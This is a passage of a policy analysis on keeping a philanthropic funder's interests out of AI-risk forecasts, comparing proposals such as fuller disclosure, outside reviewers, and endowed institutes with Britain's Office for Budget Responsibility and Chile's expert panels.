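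It also warned against looking only at money. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on global warming, the most serious independence problem is that governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Outsiders could not tell whether governments would have similar power over the AI panel's reports, or whether the panel could choose its own questions. Governments at least have no such veto over a private foundation's forecasts.

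The charge became more serious on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Because the UN itself acknowledged the conflicts, this charge is better supported than Bass's. A conflict of interest is a reason to check the panel's conclusions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

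The dispute concerns people who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, a group that partly overlaps with Coefficient Giving's circle. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so a rule excluding everyone with such ties would exclude much of the philanthropic money for AI research. Governments could replace that money, but they also have interests in AI, including companies they want to succeed.

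### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Outside forecasters also depend on a funder's continuing interest in forecasting. Coefficient Giving's forecasting programme had made 31 grants worth more than $44 million, at one count on Open Philanthropy's site. Its *Request for Proposals* invited projects that use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning, with $8 million to $10 million planned for applications received by 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced, without giving a reason, that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still consider the applications, but expected to support fewer of them than it had said.

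Applicants therefore heard the news less than three weeks after the deadline. Open Philanthropy had taken more than two years to leave criminal justice reform because, it said, sudden exits harm grantees. Existing forecasting grants may reduce the harm in this case, since the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 award was meant to last three years.

The closure did not end the funder's payments to forecasters, because its AI programme also pays them. The grant for Epoch's worldview investigations, the institute's panel of AI experts and the awards to Metaculus and FutureSearch all fell under the funder's work on AI risk. Epoch's largest grant is dated eight months after the closure. This arrangement is worse for independence in one respect, because if the AI team becomes the main customer for outside forecasts, forecasters will be working for the people with the most to lose from a low estimate.

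People already disagreed about whether forecasting deserved its own fund. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum said forecasting had led to few identifiable decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, who declared his interest, replied that the institute's work had informed AI companies' safety policies and reached senior American national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. The institute had mainly shown its case studies to its funders and let them assess the value.

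That answer may be accurate, and confidentiality is often a condition of advising governments. But it is a problem for anyone who wants the institute to act as a check on its funder, because it makes the funder the main judge of the institute's usefulness, on evidence that outsiders cannot see. He gave one public example. The tournament's forecasters had predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing tests, and had shown that progress on those tests would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. He had been told that this helped persuade Coefficient Giving to pay for better tests.

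A commenter objected that the defence would be mostly empty without its examples from AI. If so, forecasting grants should have to compete with other AI grants, which is harder than competing with forecasting on other subjects. The chief executive largely agreed. He wanted people to see the institute's work as measurement of AI, comparable to Epoch's, and argued that a small fraction of the billions going to AI policy was reasonable to spend on learning whose predictions to trust. He conceded that both experts and superforecasters had disappointed him on AI progress, and said the institute was trying to identify the people who had done best.

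AI systems could make the dispute over grants less important. He thought that they might soon produce good forecasts for less than a hundredth of what human forecasts cost, and Coefficient Giving, in its call for proposals, expected them to match or outperform the best superforecasters before long. A funder could then get thousands of forecasts without giving anyone a grant. But a thousand runs of one model share that model's errors, so by the formula above they might count as only one or two opinions. The companies that build the models would also have an interest in some of the answers, especially on how dangerous AI is.

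In the same call for proposals, Coefficient Giving said that a relevant forecast should guide action. As a counterexample, it noted that a candidate's chance of winning an election could rise from 45% to 60% without giving most people a clear reason to do anything differently. By that standard, the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report was less useful than it could have been, because Open Philanthropy had not tied any answer to a change in its spending.

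## Ways to separate forecasting from grantmaking

Until 2010, the British Treasury produced the economic forecasts behind its own budgets, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the minister in charge, signed them off. A Chancellor who forecasts faster growth can promise more spending without admitting to more borrowing. The Treasury's forecasts were consistently too optimistic, according to *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a think tank, to the body that took over forecasting. Open Philanthropy did not answer to voters, but it also employed the people whose forecasts helped decide its spending.

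### How Britain's official forecaster works

Three people, usually serving five-year terms, lead the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and its staff of about 50. The Chancellor chooses them, but the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury, can veto an appointment or a dismissal. The committee has that power over no other post. Only an act of Parliament could abolish the OBR.

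The Treasury pays for the OBR, but a Chancellor angry about this year's forecast can't easily cut its funding next year. Under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the OBR always knows its budget at least three years ahead and decides for itself how to spend it.

Parliament set the OBR's main task in law, to assess whether the public finances are sustainable. The Chancellor commissions at least two forecasts a year and decides how far ahead they look, with a minimum of five years. The OBR chooses its own methods, makes its own judgements and can start its own research. In return, it can't comment on whether a policy is a good idea and has to take the government's stated plans as given.

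The government uses the OBR's figures as its official forecast, but the Chancellor may disagree with them and must then explain why to Parliament. In September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, avoided this by announcing large tax cuts without asking for a forecast, although the OBR had offered one. Parliament has since required the OBR to publish its own estimate of the cost whenever the government announces measures worth at least 1% of GDP that no OBR forecast has covered. Temporary responses to an emergency are exempt, but the OBR can still publish an estimate if it reasonably doubts that there is an emergency.

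The Treasury can still make the forecasters' work harder at the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, wanted the OBR to test her plans against her budget rules once a year, when the law required it twice, according to a letter the Treasury Committee sent her in January 2026 (*Changes to OBR legislation*, 2026). The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, had resigned the month before, after his office accidentally released its Budget documents early. Reeves nominated the economist Jonathan Haskel to succeed him only three weeks before Haskel's hearing in July. The committee had asked for four and a half months, to leave time to find somebody else if it rejected the nominee. It approved Haskel but objected to the rush (*Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair*, 2026). By then the OBR had worked for more than seven months with two leaders instead of three.

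### Whether separation reduces optimism

Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balances by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They overestimated growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same periods. Some of the budget error may come from ordinary overspending, but Frankel thought the pattern showed that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking, and there is a great deal of room for it in AI forecasts, which look decades ahead.

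Frankel's favourite exception was Chile, which depends heavily on copper exports. Since 2000 the Chilean government has had a budget target that it may miss only if the economy is below its long-run trend or copper is below its ten-year trend price. Two panels of experts, rather than officials, estimate those trends. Chile's forecasts tended to be too pessimistic, and its government saved most of the money from a copper boom and spent it in the 2009 recession. In *A Solution to Overoptimistic Forecasts and Fiscal Procyclicality*, Frankel credits the panels more than the budget rule.

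Chile alone is weak evidence that expert panels make forecasts less optimistic. The data showing that its budget forecasts were too pessimistic cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels existed for only the last ten of those years. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa also tended to be too pessimistic about their budgets, and Frankel doesn't attribute their caution to expert panels. Canada may have wanted to avoid missing a balanced-budget target.

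Fiscal councils, public bodies that produce or check budget forecasts independently of the government, provide some further support. In one American study that Frankel reviews, the White House's budget office predicted growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress. But politicians have learned to manipulate the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts too. They pass tax cuts with an expiry date, which forces it to forecast a small loss of revenue, and say openly that they intend to extend them. Frankel concluded that formal independence was no guarantee against over-optimism.

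The OBR's record has looked better or worse depending on the year. The journalist Edmund Conway pointed out at the time, in *OBR*, that its first year-ahead growth forecast missed by 1.4 points, slightly more than the Treasury's average miss of 1.3. By 2019 its errors were smaller on average than the Treasury's had been in the decade before 2010. After the pandemic, the OBR reported in 2023 that its average errors were larger than the Treasury's at every forecast horizon. In a 2024 answer republished on Parallel Parliament, the government still called the OBR's forecasts of growth and borrowing "typically" more accurate. Both could be true, because a few very large errors can raise an average without affecting most forecasts.

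The direction of forecast errors is a better measure of independence than their size, since neither the Treasury nor the OBR could have forecast the pandemic. In an evaluation that MNI, a financial news service, quoted in 2025, the OBR found that it had been too pessimistic about the year ahead and too optimistic about the years after that. Other British forecasters had made the same mistakes. The OBR also overestimated productivity growth for most of its existence, apparently without a political reason, and cut its forecast in 2017 and again in 2025. Moving the forecast out of the Treasury removed a reason for bias but not the errors that economists share. The independent superforecasters who underestimated AI progress had the same kind of problem.

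A better forecast also doesn't make the spender behave better. *Chancellors' responses to economic news* (Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2023) examines how Chancellors had reacted to the OBR's forecasts since 2010. On the 12 occasions when the economic outlook had clearly worsened, they planned to offset only 27% of the extra borrowing on average, and they did not treat good news the same way.

### What a foundation could copy

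Coefficient Giving could copy several of these arrangements by contract. It could commit funding to forecasters three years ahead, let them choose their methods, and publicly explain its reasons whenever it rejected their forecasts. The Treasury must also respond within a year to the OBR's annual report on the public finances, and a foundation could accept the same duty.

Two of the OBR's less famous rules would have helped with the reports of 2020 to 2023. The OBR announces its release dates in advance. If Davidson's takeoff report had had a publication date from the start, its appearance two months after ChatGPT would have raised no suspicion. The law also requires the OBR to check its past forecasts every year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explained why borrowing in 2024–25 was £152 billion, when the OBR had forecast £87 billion a year ahead. Inflation and interest rates had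 stayed higher than expected, and the government had decided to spend more. A funder could publish similar explanations for its short-range forecasts, such as how much companies will spend on training AI models.

A contract could not give a foundation an equivalent of Parliament, though. The Treasury Committee can refuse a bad appointment because its members owe their seats to voters, not the Chancellor. A foundation answers to its donors, who have a stake in the outcome, and anyone it chose to oversee its forecasters would owe the position to the foundation, at least at the start. Evaluation is also much harder, because a forecast of existential catastrophe may never resolve, whereas British borrowing can be counted at the end of each budget year.

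The lesson about bias also may not apply directly, because everyone knew which forecast a Chancellor would prefer, while critics disagree about whether a high or low estimate was convenient for Open Philanthropy. Separating forecasting from grantmaking might therefore raise its estimates, lower them, or leave them unchanged.

### Five proposals

The options for keeping the funder's interests out of its forecasts differ mainly in how much control the funder gives up.

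| Proposal | Closest precedent | What it improves | What it leaves alone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure | The published reviews of Carlsmith's report | Outsiders' ability to spot problems | The problems | Staff time |
| Reviewers chosen by a third party | The Future Fund's superforecaster panel | Choice of reviewers and judges | Choice of questions, staff interests | A few hundred thousand dollars |
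| Spending rules fixed in advance | Chile's budget rule | The funder's response to the answer | Bias in the forecast itself | Freedom to use judgement |
| An institute with guaranteed money | The OBR | Staff pressures, dependence, choice of questions | Who chooses to work there | Roughly $40 million to $100 million |
| Several funders paying jointly | The UN's scientific panel on AI | Dependence on one donor | Donors' shared opinions | Slower decisions |

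### Fuller disclosure

Open Philanthropy has already published its reasoning and most of the reviews of Carlsmith's report. Having to show their work helps forecasters as well as readers, because it discourages judgements that forecasters would not want to defend in public, as the OBR's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2017) argued.

With each future report, Coefficient Giving could disclose facts that previously stayed private, such as who chose the question, how it found the reviewers and which of them it had funded. It could also collect staff members' estimates anonymously and publish the range, as it did for the judges of its 2023 contest. Readers could then see whether published figures were consistently less alarming than the staff's views, a question that participants in the LessWrong thread were still arguing about years later. If staff can't yet reveal an estimate, they could publish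 a hash of it, as one participant suggested, which would at least show that the estimate existed by that date.

Separating forecasting from grantmaking mostly takes staff time, which has been an obstacle to similar efforts before. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing notes of its conversations with experts because the practice grew unwieldy. Small grantmaking teams also tend to write their rules after they start making grants. In the forum thread *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager of another fund that makes AI safety grants hoped to have a more formal conflict-of-interest policy by the next round of grants.

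Publishing staff estimates would also make it easier for grantees to adopt them, which the staff member who refused to answer Shah was trying to prevent. Publishing them only after a round of grants is over would reduce that problem but not solve it.

Disclosure helps most with private interests such as shares, where readers have some idea of what bias to expect, and less with institutional conflicts. If a report puts the risk at 5% and notes that the researcher's employer runs a large AI programme, readers know to be suspicious but can't tell whether the fair figure is 2% or 15%.

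### Judges and reviewers chosen by someone else

The best-developed suggestion of this kind is Thorstad's proposal that experts from outside the funder make up most of the panel for the 2023 contest. He would have looked for mid-career or senior experts with substantial research records and the respect of their fields, and perhaps the heads of other foundations. He thought outsiders might also nominate or review entries in the early rounds.

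Another exchange in the thread under Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement shows the limits of the idea. Mathers asked Thorstad how he thought Open Philanthropy should divide its money between AI and other causes, and whether he would recommend the same procedure to a university considering a new department or a chief executive setting strategy. Thorstad answered by describing how foundations normally run scientific prizes. His answer was good on prizes but left open how to divide the money. A panel of eminent researchers can tell a funder which essay is best, but the funder still has to decide how much that essay should affect its spending.

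Having an outsider choose matters most for reviewers. Inviting a few different people would have changed the median of the reviews of Carlsmith's report, and readers have to trust that Open Philanthropy didn't choose the reviewers with that in mind. A third party could have removed this doubt by choosing them instead. For example, a scientific academy could list sixty qualified people, including economists and computer scientists who have never written about AI risk, and pick twelve at random. The funder would pay the fees and learn the names when everyone else did.

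The Treasury Committee's experience suggests that an outside body limited to approving the funder's candidates has little power unless it has time to ask for a different candidate and its own knowledge of who else is available. In AI safety, few people could advise it on alternatives, and they know one another.

Hiring better reviewers would cost little, since the superforecaster contract came to about 0.15% of what Open Philanthropy gave to technical AI safety research in 2025. But better reviewers don't help much if the question is badly framed. Garfinkel, for example, had to put a number on a claim he had trouble picturing. Reviewers therefore need the right to change the questions, or at least to publish their objections beside the answers. Even then, the funder can acknowledge the reviews and carry on as before, as Open Philanthropy more or less did with the superforecasters.

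### Rules fixed in advance

A funder could remedy that by committing itself to a diverse group's judgement, as Mathers proposes, but no AI funder seems to have tried this. The Future Fund came closest when it offered prize money to anyone who could change its mind, but it made no promise about its grants.

The invented funder that gives $60 million of its $100 million to AI safety shows why a rule could matter. If the estimated risk doubles from 10% to 20%, AI's weight rises from 60 to 120 and its share of the budget to $75 million. If a later forecast brings the risk back to 10%, the budget should return to $60 million. But if the funder makes the full increase and only 27% of the cut, the proportion that the IFS found for Chancellors facing bad news, AI keeps about $71 million, or about $11 million more than before the forecasts changed. This can happen without dishonesty, because cutting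 grants is less pleasant than increasing them.

A rule that ties spending to the funder's own forecast could easily make the forecast more biased. Members of the euro have agreed to keep their budget deficits under 3% of GDP. Frankel found that their official forecasts were more biased than other countries', especially in booms, because it was easier to change the forecast than the budget. For each percentage point that output was above trend, their budget forecasts for two or three years ahead were overoptimistic by about another 0.5% of GDP. If Coefficient Giving announced that it would halve its AI programme if its risk estimate fell below 2%, its own researchers would have a strong reason to keep the estimate above 2%. A rule of this kind needs forecasters who don't work for the funder, so it is best used in addition to outside forecasting.

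Budgets should also change gradually. Under a fixed threshold, a shift in a panel's estimate from 2.1% to 1.9% could end a programme. A funder could instead agree to move its budget halfway to the level the new estimate implies. In the example, a fall in the estimated risk from 10% to 2% would ordinarily cut the AI budget from $60 million to $23 million. The halfway rule would keep it at about $42 million until the next forecast confirmed the result.

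Some funders would find even that too mechanical, and Britain's cap on welfare spending offers a softer model. If the OBR finds that the government has broken the cap, the responsible minister must either propose savings or explain to the House of Commons why the extra spending is justified, and the House then votes. Similarly, Coefficient Giving's board could either follow the outside estimate or publish its reasons for not doing so within, say, a month. Under such a rule, someone responsible for Open Philanthropy's budget, and not just Carlsmith, would have had to explain why the money stayed where it was, though Open Philanthropy could still have rejected the superforecasters' 1%.

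The main objection to relying on outside forecasters is that they may be wrong. A funder that had committed to following the superforecasters' 2022 views on AI would have based its budget on forecasts that underestimated AI progress. This risk is serious and a good reason for a funder to keep the right to disagree, but it is a weaker reason not to explain why it disagrees.

Funders could also find ways around a rule, as governments do. A funder might move AI grants into programmes the rule doesn't cover. Coefficient Giving's AI programme already pays for some forecasting, and a grant to guard against engineered pandemics could easily include AI work. The funder might also not ask for a forecast in an awkward year, as Kwarteng did. A fixed date for each forecast would deal with that, and the contract could let the forecasters publish one without being asked if the AI budget changed by more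 than, say, a fifth.

### An institute the funder cannot defund

Critics of Open Philanthropy's forecasts have mostly asked for better judges. Nobody in these disputes seems to have proposed a separate institute with money the funder can't take back. Frankel made a similar suggestion in his own field, that governments should give panels like Chile's the kind of legal protection against dismissal that central bank governors have. A private funder could get a similar effect by giving the money to a trust whose trustees it can't replace.

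Forethought, the small research group where Davidson now works, gives an idea of the cost. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists a 2026 budget of $4.1 million, or $5.1 million with the expansion it hoped for. To cover that permanently by spending 5% of an endowment each year, a funder would have to give $82 million to $102 million. A fixed ten-year grant would cost $41 million to $51 million, before inflation and any investment returns. The grant suits a funder that expects transformative AI fairly soon, since one that thinks the question will be settled in fifteen years has little reason to endow the work for a century.

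The funder could afford either sum, since its staff expected to direct about $1 billion to AI in 2026. The institute's researchers could then tell the funder that its largest programme was a mistake without losing their jobs. They could also choose their own questions, including how much grants reduce the risk, a question Carlsmith set aside.

An institute with guaranteed funding may spend decades producing work that nobody needs, and its leaders may be bad at their jobs. British law requires an outside review of the OBR every five years, and Hughes's resignation shows that independent forecasters can still answer for mistakes. He told MPs that he had immediately started an investigation with an outside cyber-security expert and had taken full responsibility for its findings (UK Parliament). An endowed institute would need someone other than the funder who could demand the same reviews and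 accountability.

The institute's forecasts could also become less relevant to the decisions they were meant to inform. The OBR avoids this because the government has to give it information, including policies still in development. A funder would similarly have to show the institute its draft budgets and trust it to keep them from grantees, who would very much like to see them.

Recruitment is the hardest problem, because the people who apply to an institute for forecasting AI will mostly think AI is important, whoever pays them. That is the main argument for requiring such an institute to hire some economists, historians or insurance analysts with no previous interest in AI.

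### Forethought as a test

Forethought's public appeal, *Donate*, lists Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team among the groups that inspired Forethought and no longer exist. In a testimonial there, Kokotajlo called Forethought "basically a spiritual successor" to that team and to the Future of Humanity Institute.

In one way, Forethought is clearly more independent than the team it succeeds, because nobody at Coefficient Giving can assign Davidson a question or delay one of his papers. It published more than 20 research papers in its first year, and several challenge the usual priorities of AI funders. Forethought argues that most work so far has focused on AI systems with the wrong goals, and that other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, are more neglected. Coefficient Giving could read that as a criticism of how it has divided its AI money.

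Forethought's funding is much less secure than the OBR's. When it published its fundraiser in late 2025, it had enough money to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It was asking for $2.4 million to cover that budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well.

Forethought had endorsements from Coefficient Giving and Longview, another adviser to philanthropists, instead of a grant from Good Ventures. An endorsement still creates dependence, and it is less secure than a multi-year grant. Coefficient Giving could stop recommending Forethought at any time without breaking a promise, and donors would probably take that as a judgment on its work.

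All four testimonials also come from the small circle of people involved in the dispute over Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Carlsmith wrote the report on AI risk, and Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda reviewed it. Zach Freitas-Groff won a prize in the 2023 contest and is now an AI programme officer at Longview, which recommends Forethought. The testimonials therefore don't give donors an outside opinion of Forethought, though the praise may be deserved and fundraising appeals naturally quote admirers.

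Forethought is also close to the companies it studies. It advises staff at leading AI companies on some of the risks it has identified, and its researchers have contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which involves 33 countries and intergovernmental bodies. These ties give its work a better chance of being useful, but they could also make the group reluctant to reach conclusions that would end them.

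The larger limit is that Forethought's mission assumes superintelligent AI is coming. A researcher there can argue about how fast it will arrive or which danger comes first, but concluding that it was a century away would undermine the organisation's reason for existing, much as an Open Philanthropy researcher could have undermined a grant programme at their own organisation. Forethought is therefore a good source of new ideas for people who already fund AI work, but it is poorly placed to advise them on whether to fund it. It doesn't claim to offer that advice, and Coefficient Giving has no duty to reply to its findings.

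A few changes would bring Forethought closer to the OBR's position. Donors could commit money for three or more years at a time. Forethought could publish how much of its income comes through Coefficient Giving's recommendations. Coefficient Giving could promise to respond in writing to one Forethought report a year, chosen by Forethought.

### Several funders and the new AI money

If five funders share the cost of an institute equally, one that dislikes a finding can withdraw only a fifth of the budget. Sharing the cost works less well if every funder must also approve the research programme. Good Ventures refused for a time to support work on digital minds, and if five donors each had a veto, the institute might lose five such subjects. The donors would have to agree to pay into a common fund and let the institute choose its own questions.

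The funders would also need different advisers from one another. Hazell estimates that AI safety has very few grantmakers, so several foundations could easily be taking advice from the same few friends. Coefficient Giving's shared funds bring in more donors but not more advisers. Its outside donors have also shown little interest in AI so far. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that they had given more than $300 million on its advice by the time it changed its name, mostly for global health.

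That could change quickly if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Fortune (2026) reported a Forbes estimate that about $300 billion in new wealth could reach philanthropy over several years. Berger's estimate is $40 billion a year, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That would add about 6.5% to American charitable giving, which totaled $617 billion in 2025. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicted that effective altruist causes would receive tens of billions of dollars.

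Thousands of new donors would in one sense be what a field dependent on Coefficient Giving needs, because they would have their own opinions and no history with that funder. Some already support causes unrelated to their employers. A campaign against factory farming, whose organisers held dinners with staff at AI companies including OpenAI, raised $2.3 million, and donors claimed its first $250,000 of matching money in less than two days.

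But many of these donors would hold the same shares. Suppose an institute has five equal donors, and each has a 20% chance of stopping in a given year. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance of losing three or more at once is about 6%, and the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 3,000. If all five hold the same AI stock and would stop only if it crashed, the chance of losing all five is 20%. The institute would also lose its money just when a funder would most want to know whether AI had been overrated.

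The donors' effect on the forecasts is harder to predict. Their shares give them a reason to prefer fast progress and light regulation, but people who give to AI safety are presumably worried enough to accept some loss. These motives might partly cancel out, though the earlier dispute about alarm and respectability suggests that people would disagree about which had more influence.

As with Moskovitz and Tuna's stake, selling the shares would loosen the tie to the industry, and new donors could sell theirs before they give. A $100 million endowment would take 0.25% of a single year's $40 billion. The listings would therefore be a rare chance to fund an AI forecaster that has no further obligations to anyone, provided the new donors are willing to fund research they can't direct.
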